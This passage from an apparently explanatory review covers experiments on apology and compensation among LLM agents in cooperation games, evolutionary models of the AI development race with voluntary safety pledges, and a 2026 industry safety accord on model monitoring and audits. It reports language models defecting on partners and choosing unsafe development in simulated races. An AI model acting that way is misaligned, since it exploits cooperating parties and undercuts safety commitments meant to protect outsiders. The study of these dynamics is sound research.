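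Claude's results show the opposite pattern, although with so few trials the difference could be chance. After paying, Claude cooperated in only five of 14 trials. Mistral cooperated in 18 of 30 after paying, but its partner cooperated only once. Mistral was also the only model to pay after mutual defection. It paid in all 30 of those trials, 2 points on average, and eight of them led to mutual cooperation.

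The models that paid more on average also reached mutual cooperation more often. But there were only four models, each paired with a copy of itself, so the correlation could equally reflect each model's general tendency to cooperate.

Comparing the two experiments avoids part of the problem, because the researchers decided whether compensation was available. Exploited GPT-5.5 agents cooperated in 97% of trials (58 of 60) when compensation was available, compared with 66% after free apologies. Exploited Gemini agents cooperated in 35% (21 of 60), compared with 46%. The comparison is rough because the free-apology figures come mostly from trials with a history, which the compensation trials lacked. It suggests that the option to compensate won't restore cooperation if agents seldom use it.

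### Comparison with the evolutionary models

The sincerity threshold has a counterpart in these games. Against a partner who always cooperates and forgives, an agent that defects and apologises every round loses only the points it takes on as compensation. If it always cooperated, it would lose 2 points a round in the conventional and mild games and 5 in the harsh one. Defecting and apologising is therefore the better strategy unless the compensation exceeds that loss.

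All four average payments are above 2 and at most 5. The averages combine the three games, so they don't show whether agents paid more in the harsh one. If agents paid about the same in each game, their payments were large enough to deter cheating in two games but not in the harsh one, where Gemini's average would only cancel out the gain from cheating.

The mild game is the easiest to compare with the theory because it is structured like the donation game. An agent that cooperates loses 2 points and spares its partner a loss of 8, so c = 2 and b = 8. Transfers of 3.5 to 5 points would fall between these values, enough to make cheating unprofitable but too little to compensate the victim in full. In the main evolutionary model, every player forgives an apology of that size, whereas Mistral's exploited agents almost never did.

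Neither that result nor GPT-5.5's perfect record is evidence for or against the evolutionary models. Ufeoshi and colleagues didn't assign apologies or payments at random, so the agents that paid may have differed in other ways from those that didn't. No commitment was in force, and an agent that refused to apologise owed nothing. The models predict that apology does much worse under those conditions. Nothing evolved either, as no agent copied a more successful one and no strategy spread or died out.

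Play also ended after a single move, although the prompts described a repeated game. In the evolutionary models, an apology is worth paying for because it preserves many future rounds of cooperation, and a cheat profits by repeatedly defecting and apologising. Here the payment only changed the penalties that the agents saw before their last move. The experiment therefore doesn't settle what a program loses by paying, the question that Lenaerts and colleagues left open in 2016. The defections also weren't mistakes, because the prompt told the agent which option it had chosen.

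A closer test would put agents under an enforced agreement for many rounds, introduce accidental defections and randomly assign payments above and below the threshold. The timing of the defections might also matter. *Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) studied teams of language models that could pay to check a teammate's work. Four of the six models checked a consistently reliable teammate 60–85% less than they did without any record of past games. They regained trust slowly after failures, and two failures close together made the two Claude models much more suspicious of that teammate than two spread far apart. The evolutionary models treat every mistake alike, so a fixed apology payment may be too small for the second of two failures in quick succession. This remains untested because Chen's agents could not apologise.

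These results may not apply to newer models, which have since replaced the four that Ufeoshi and colleagues tested between August and October 2026. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, found that cooperation by OpenAI's models fell from 50.3% to 1.5% over four generations, while cooperation by Google's rose from 8.3% to 56.8%. Because changes between generations can be this large, GPT-5.5's readiness to pay and Mistral's refusal to forgive don't reliably predict how their successors behave.

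## Safety commitments in models of the AI race

Companies racing to build advanced AI face a similar choice between cooperating and defecting. All of them may prefer careful development, but careful work is slower, and the first to finish may take most of the profit. Han, Pereira, Santos and Lenaerts modelled this race in 2020. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021), Han, Lenaerts and colleagues then let the developers agree, before the race starts, to work safely.

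### Three zones of risk

Two developers choose between safe and unsafe work in every round. Safe work costs 1 point and moves a developer forward one step, while unsafe work costs nothing and moves it s steps, where s > 1. The developers also share a market income of 4 points per round in proportion to their speed. The first to complete W steps wins a prize B, which they split if they finish together. A winner who worked unsafely loses everything with probability r. In the basic version, each developer is either always safe or always unsafe.

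The model counts payoffs per round. Han and colleagues set the length of a safe race at W = 100 rounds and the prize at B = 10,000 points, so the prize is worth 100 points per round in a safe race. An unsafe winner finishes s times sooner, so its prize is worth s times as much per round. The market income and the cost of safety are tiny by comparison and can be ignored.

Take the prize per round of a safe race as 1. Two safe developers earn 1/2 each, and a safe developer racing an unsafe one earns nothing. An unsafe developer earns s(1 − r) against a safe one and s(1 − r)/2 against another unsafe one. Two safe developers therefore do better than two unsafe ones when

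r > 1 − 1/s.

Imitation favours safe work only if it also passes the risk-dominance test, 1/2 + 0 > s(1 − r) + s(1 − r)/2, which gives

r > 1 − 1/(3s).

At s = 1.5 these limits are 1/3 and 7/9. The table shows one risk from each of the three zones they create.

| Risk r | Safe, with safe | Safe, with unsafe | Unsafe, with safe | Unsafe, with unsafe | Better for both | Favoured by imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
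| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.2 | 0.6 | unsafe | unsafe |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | safe | unsafe |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.075 | safe | safe |

The two developers face a dilemma only in the middle zone of risk. When the risk is lower, both gain from taking it, and when it is higher, it deters them without any rules.

The low-risk zone depends heavily on counting payoffs per round. If developers cared about the total prize, s would drop out of both conditions. Two safe developers would then do better at almost any risk, and imitation would favour safe work above r = 2/3. Counting per round makes sense for a company that can start another race as soon as one ends, but less so for a single race towards a decisive technology.

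### Pledges that bind only those who make them

A regulator could punish all unsafe work, but in the low-risk zone this would suppress work that benefits both developers. To punish only in the dilemma zone, the regulator would have to know the risk in advance. Han and colleagues point out that people often learn what a technology does only once it is widespread and hard to control.

Their alternative is to let developers pledge safety to each other. The pledge takes effect only if both agree, and it carries a small cost per round. Anyone who breaks it can be slowed down, while a developer who never pledged can work unsafely without penalty. The model has five strategies:

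| Strategy | Pledges? | If both have pledged | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punishing pledger (PS) | yes | works safely and slows a partner who doesn't | works unsafely |
| Non-punishing pledger (AS-in) | yes | works safely | works unsafely |
| Pledge-breaker (AU-in) | yes | works unsafely | works unsafely |
| Safe refuser (AS-out) | no | – | works safely |
| Open risk-taker (AU-out) | no | – | works unsafely |

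In peer punishment, a developer that slows a pledge-breaker also slows itself. With institutional punishment, an outside body slows the pledge-breaker without slowing the other developer, so the model can leave out the strategy of pledging and punishing those who break their pledge.

In the group's earlier commitment model, proposers could refuse to play with anyone who rejected the agreement. A company can't make its competitors leave the race, but it can stop working safely when they refuse to pledge. A pledger facing an open risk-taker therefore earns what another open risk-taker would, minus the cost of offering the pledge. Apart from that cost, the two strategies differ only in what they earn against their own kind, which is 1/2 for pledgers and s(1 − r)/2 for risk-takers. Pledgers are risk-dominant when r > 1 − 1/s, which is also when safe work is better for both companies, so the dilemma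 disappears against open risk-takers.

The sanction is aimed at developers who break their pledge. Without it, they exploit safe partners just as unsafe developers do in the basic model, and the limit returns to 7/9. In the main simulations, punishment lowers the offender's speed by 1, from 1.5 to 0.5. It also lowers the punisher's speed, by 0.3 in one setting and by 1, to a standstill, in another. The following limits are calculated the same way, counting only the prize and ignoring the first round, when punishment has not yet begun.

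| Comparison | Safe work favoured, cheap punishment | Safe work favoured, expensive punishment |
|---|---|---|
| No punishment | r above 0.78 | r above 0.78 |
| Punishing all unsafe work | any r | r above 0.6 |
| Pledgers against open risk-takers | r above 0.33 | r above 0.33 |
| Pledgers against pledge-breakers | any r | r above 0.6 |

In Han and colleagues' simulations, punishing all unsafe work suppressed too much of it when punishers lost little by punishing, and too little when they lost a lot. When developers could pledge to work safely, those who openly took risks dominated at low risk. Pledgers who punished dominated in the lower part of the dilemma zone, and developers who worked safely but refused to pledge dominated at high risk. Some pledge-breakers survived when punishers lost a lot by punishing. Institutional punishment gave similar results, but it was less effective in the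 dilemma zone when the slowdown it imposed was halved.

The model does not specify how one company would slow another. Han and colleagues suggest that legal contracts could provide enforcement and that damage to the offender's public reputation could be one punishment. Neither measure might slow a company with a large lead by much.

### Harm to outsiders

When Han and colleagues call unsafe work "collectively preferred", they count only the two developers. Their calculation leaves out users, bystanders and anyone else a disaster might harm.

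Suppose a disaster costs outsiders h times the value of the prize. Unsafe work is then better for everyone together only when

r < (1 − 1/s)/(1 + h).

With s = 1.5, the risk below which unsafe work is desirable falls from 1/3 to 1/6 if the harm equals the prize, to 1/30 if the harm is nine times as large, and towards zero as the harm grows further. The developers' own payoffs don't change, so open risk-takers still spread at any risk below 1/3. With the ninefold harm, a voluntary system would therefore leave harmful work unpunished at risks between 1/30 and 1/3, and punishing all unsafe work would be the better policy if it required few resources. Benefits to outsiders from faster innovation would raise the limit, and the case against over-regulation relies on such benefits.

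The developers also compare expected payoffs, which already include the chance of disaster, whereas real companies see only what has happened so far. If disasters are rare, companies that skip safety precautions will look more successful until a disaster occurs, and others may copy them even in the high-risk zone.

### People and language models in the race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had pairs of people play a version of the race online. Each race had a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and after every later round, for an average of nine rounds. Safe work moved a player forward one step per round, and unsafe work 1.5. Two safe players earned 1 point each per round, and two unsafe players 2 each. If only one worked unsafely, that player earned 2.4 and the other 0.6. The player ahead at the end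 won 100 points, and tied players won 50 each. A winner could lose everything, with a probability equal to the maximum risk times the share of rounds in which that player had worked unsafely.

The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%. If players are either always safe or always unsafe, each level falls in a different one of the model's three zones. Two safe players earn 59 points each on average, while two unsafe players earn about 61 each at a maximum risk of 10%, 27 at 60% and 7 at 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han's evolutionary model adds two strategies that copy the rival's last move, one starting safe and one unsafe. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues reconstructed the model's predictions under strong selection in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026). The table compares these predictions with what people did from the second round on.

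| Maximum risk | Participants | Unsafe choices by people | Unsafe choices predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64% | 99.2% |
| 60% | 105 | 56% | 98.0% |
| 90% | 136 | 56% | 1.9% |

The preregistered comparison of the two higher risk levels showed no difference. The difference between those two groups and the 10% group was barely significant, and one figure caption has it the wrong way round. The researchers added the 10% group later, and 67 of its 97 members were from South Africa, compared with 24 of 105 in the 60% group, so the risk level may not be the only cause of the difference. The evolutionary model came close to the human results only with much weaker selection and more frequent random changes of strategy.

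The game's rules may help explain why a maximum risk of 90% deterred so few people. Always working unsafely is a bad strategy at this risk level, but a single unsafe round can greatly increase a player's expected payoff. In a nine-round race against a player who is always safe, one unsafe round raises it from 59 points to about 99, because it gives the player the lead and only a 10% chance of losing everything.

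The rival's previous move predicted a player's choice better than the risk level did. The regressions cover 2,888 decisions by 338 participants in 172 pairs. For a player who had just worked safely and had an average lead, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high after a rival's unsafe move as after a safe one (coefficient 0.607). This analysis was exploratory. In the preregistered type of model, which allows for differences between pairs, the coefficient was 0.282 and narrowly missed significance (p = 0.057). Neither result establishes that the rival's move caused the player's choice, because the rival may have been responding to what the player did earlier.

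The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker still. Players who were behind chose unsafe work more often if both players had just worked safely, but this result was only just significant (p = 0.048) and lost significance when the analysis left out the player's first move. After a player's own unsafe move, the estimated effect of being behind disappeared or reversed. Players' attitudes to risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, did not predict their choices.

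Pham and colleagues had seven language models play the same race. Over the first five rounds, the share of unsafe choices ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, compared with 56% for people. Claude Opus 5 almost always made the unsafe choice when the risk was lowest and almost never when it was highest, much as the evolutionary model predicts. In the models tested with different instructions, describing the company's executive as a risk-taker instead of as cautious raised the share of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points.

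Choices like these are hard to interpret if a model loses track of the game. Pham and colleagues tested how well one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, followed it. The model recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly 17% of the time. The seven models in the comparison with people didn't take this test, so they may have followed the game better.

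### What accidental breaches would add

Neither the 2021 model nor the two experiments include accidental breaches, apology or forgiveness. The 2021 model has pledges and sanctions, but every breach is deliberate. The experiments have no pledges to break. Their closest equivalent to forgiveness is the strategy in the evolutionary model that returns to safe work when the rival does, but the rival keeps the ground it gained. Fernández Domingos and Han name commitment, monitoring and liability as subjects for future work.

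The rules of the experiment show why an apology would be harder to arrange in a race. Suppose two players have pledged safety and one works unsafely by mistake in one of nine rounds. The offender earns an extra 1.4 points in that round, and the half-step lead also turns a shared prize into an outright win. The victim's payoff falls from 59 points to 8.6. In the donation game, an offender who apologizes has to give up more than it saved by defecting. Giving up 1.5 points here would exceed the extra points from the unsafe round, but the offender would still keep nearly all of its total gain.

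The offender could instead give up the half step, for example by pausing or by redoing the skipped safety work, so that the players are level again. A small payment would remove the extra income from the round. Redoing the work could also remove the chance of losing everything, which pausing alone would not. Giving up the half step and the extra income would be a repair in the sense of the apology models, because it would cancel the advantage and let the agreement continue.

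Such a repair would work only if rivals detected the breach. In these games both players see every move, but a company may not find out for months, or ever, that a competitor skipped a test. As with the apology payment, the repayment would have to double if rivals detected only half of all breaches, which here means a whole step. Repayment also has to happen before the race ends, because a developer who has already won can't give back a lead. One who is about to win has little reason to keep the agreement going.

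An extended model would also need a rule for ending a sanction. If pledged developers sometimes break the pledge by accident, the existing punishment would slow honest developers too, and peer punishment that greatly slows the punisher would bring their partners to a standstill. Forgiveness would mean lifting the slowdown once the offender had given up its lead. These studies leave open whether developers who forgive would do better than those who abandon the pledge, and how large the repayment would have to be.

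### The White House Accord

In September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes four layers of control. For safety, each company promises to monitor its models, have an internal team check that the controls work, bring in an independent auditor or evaluator, and have a board committee oversee the results.

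Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but it states no consequences for a company that ignores it, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). In the race model, a pledge without a sanction does not resolve the dilemma, because a company can sign, cut corners on safety and keep its lead. The model may be too pessimistic, since customers, courts or a later law could still penalise a company that broke its pledge. Free Press Journal reports that the signatories left room for legislation.

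Under the Accord, the internal team must ensure that "any issues are remediated", which presumably means fixing the model or the faulty control. An apology in the evolutionary models requires more, because the offender also gives something up to the injured party. The terms that Free Press Journal quotes don't require a company to pause, compensate competitors or give up time it saved by breaking its commitments.

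Outside audits could help detect breaches, but under the quoted terms the auditors report to the company's own board, so competitors might never learn of a breach. The audits have also yet to begin. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that the companies agreed in December to form their internal teams and hire auditors by the end of 2026. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum standards for their internal controls and aim to have their board committees review compliance.
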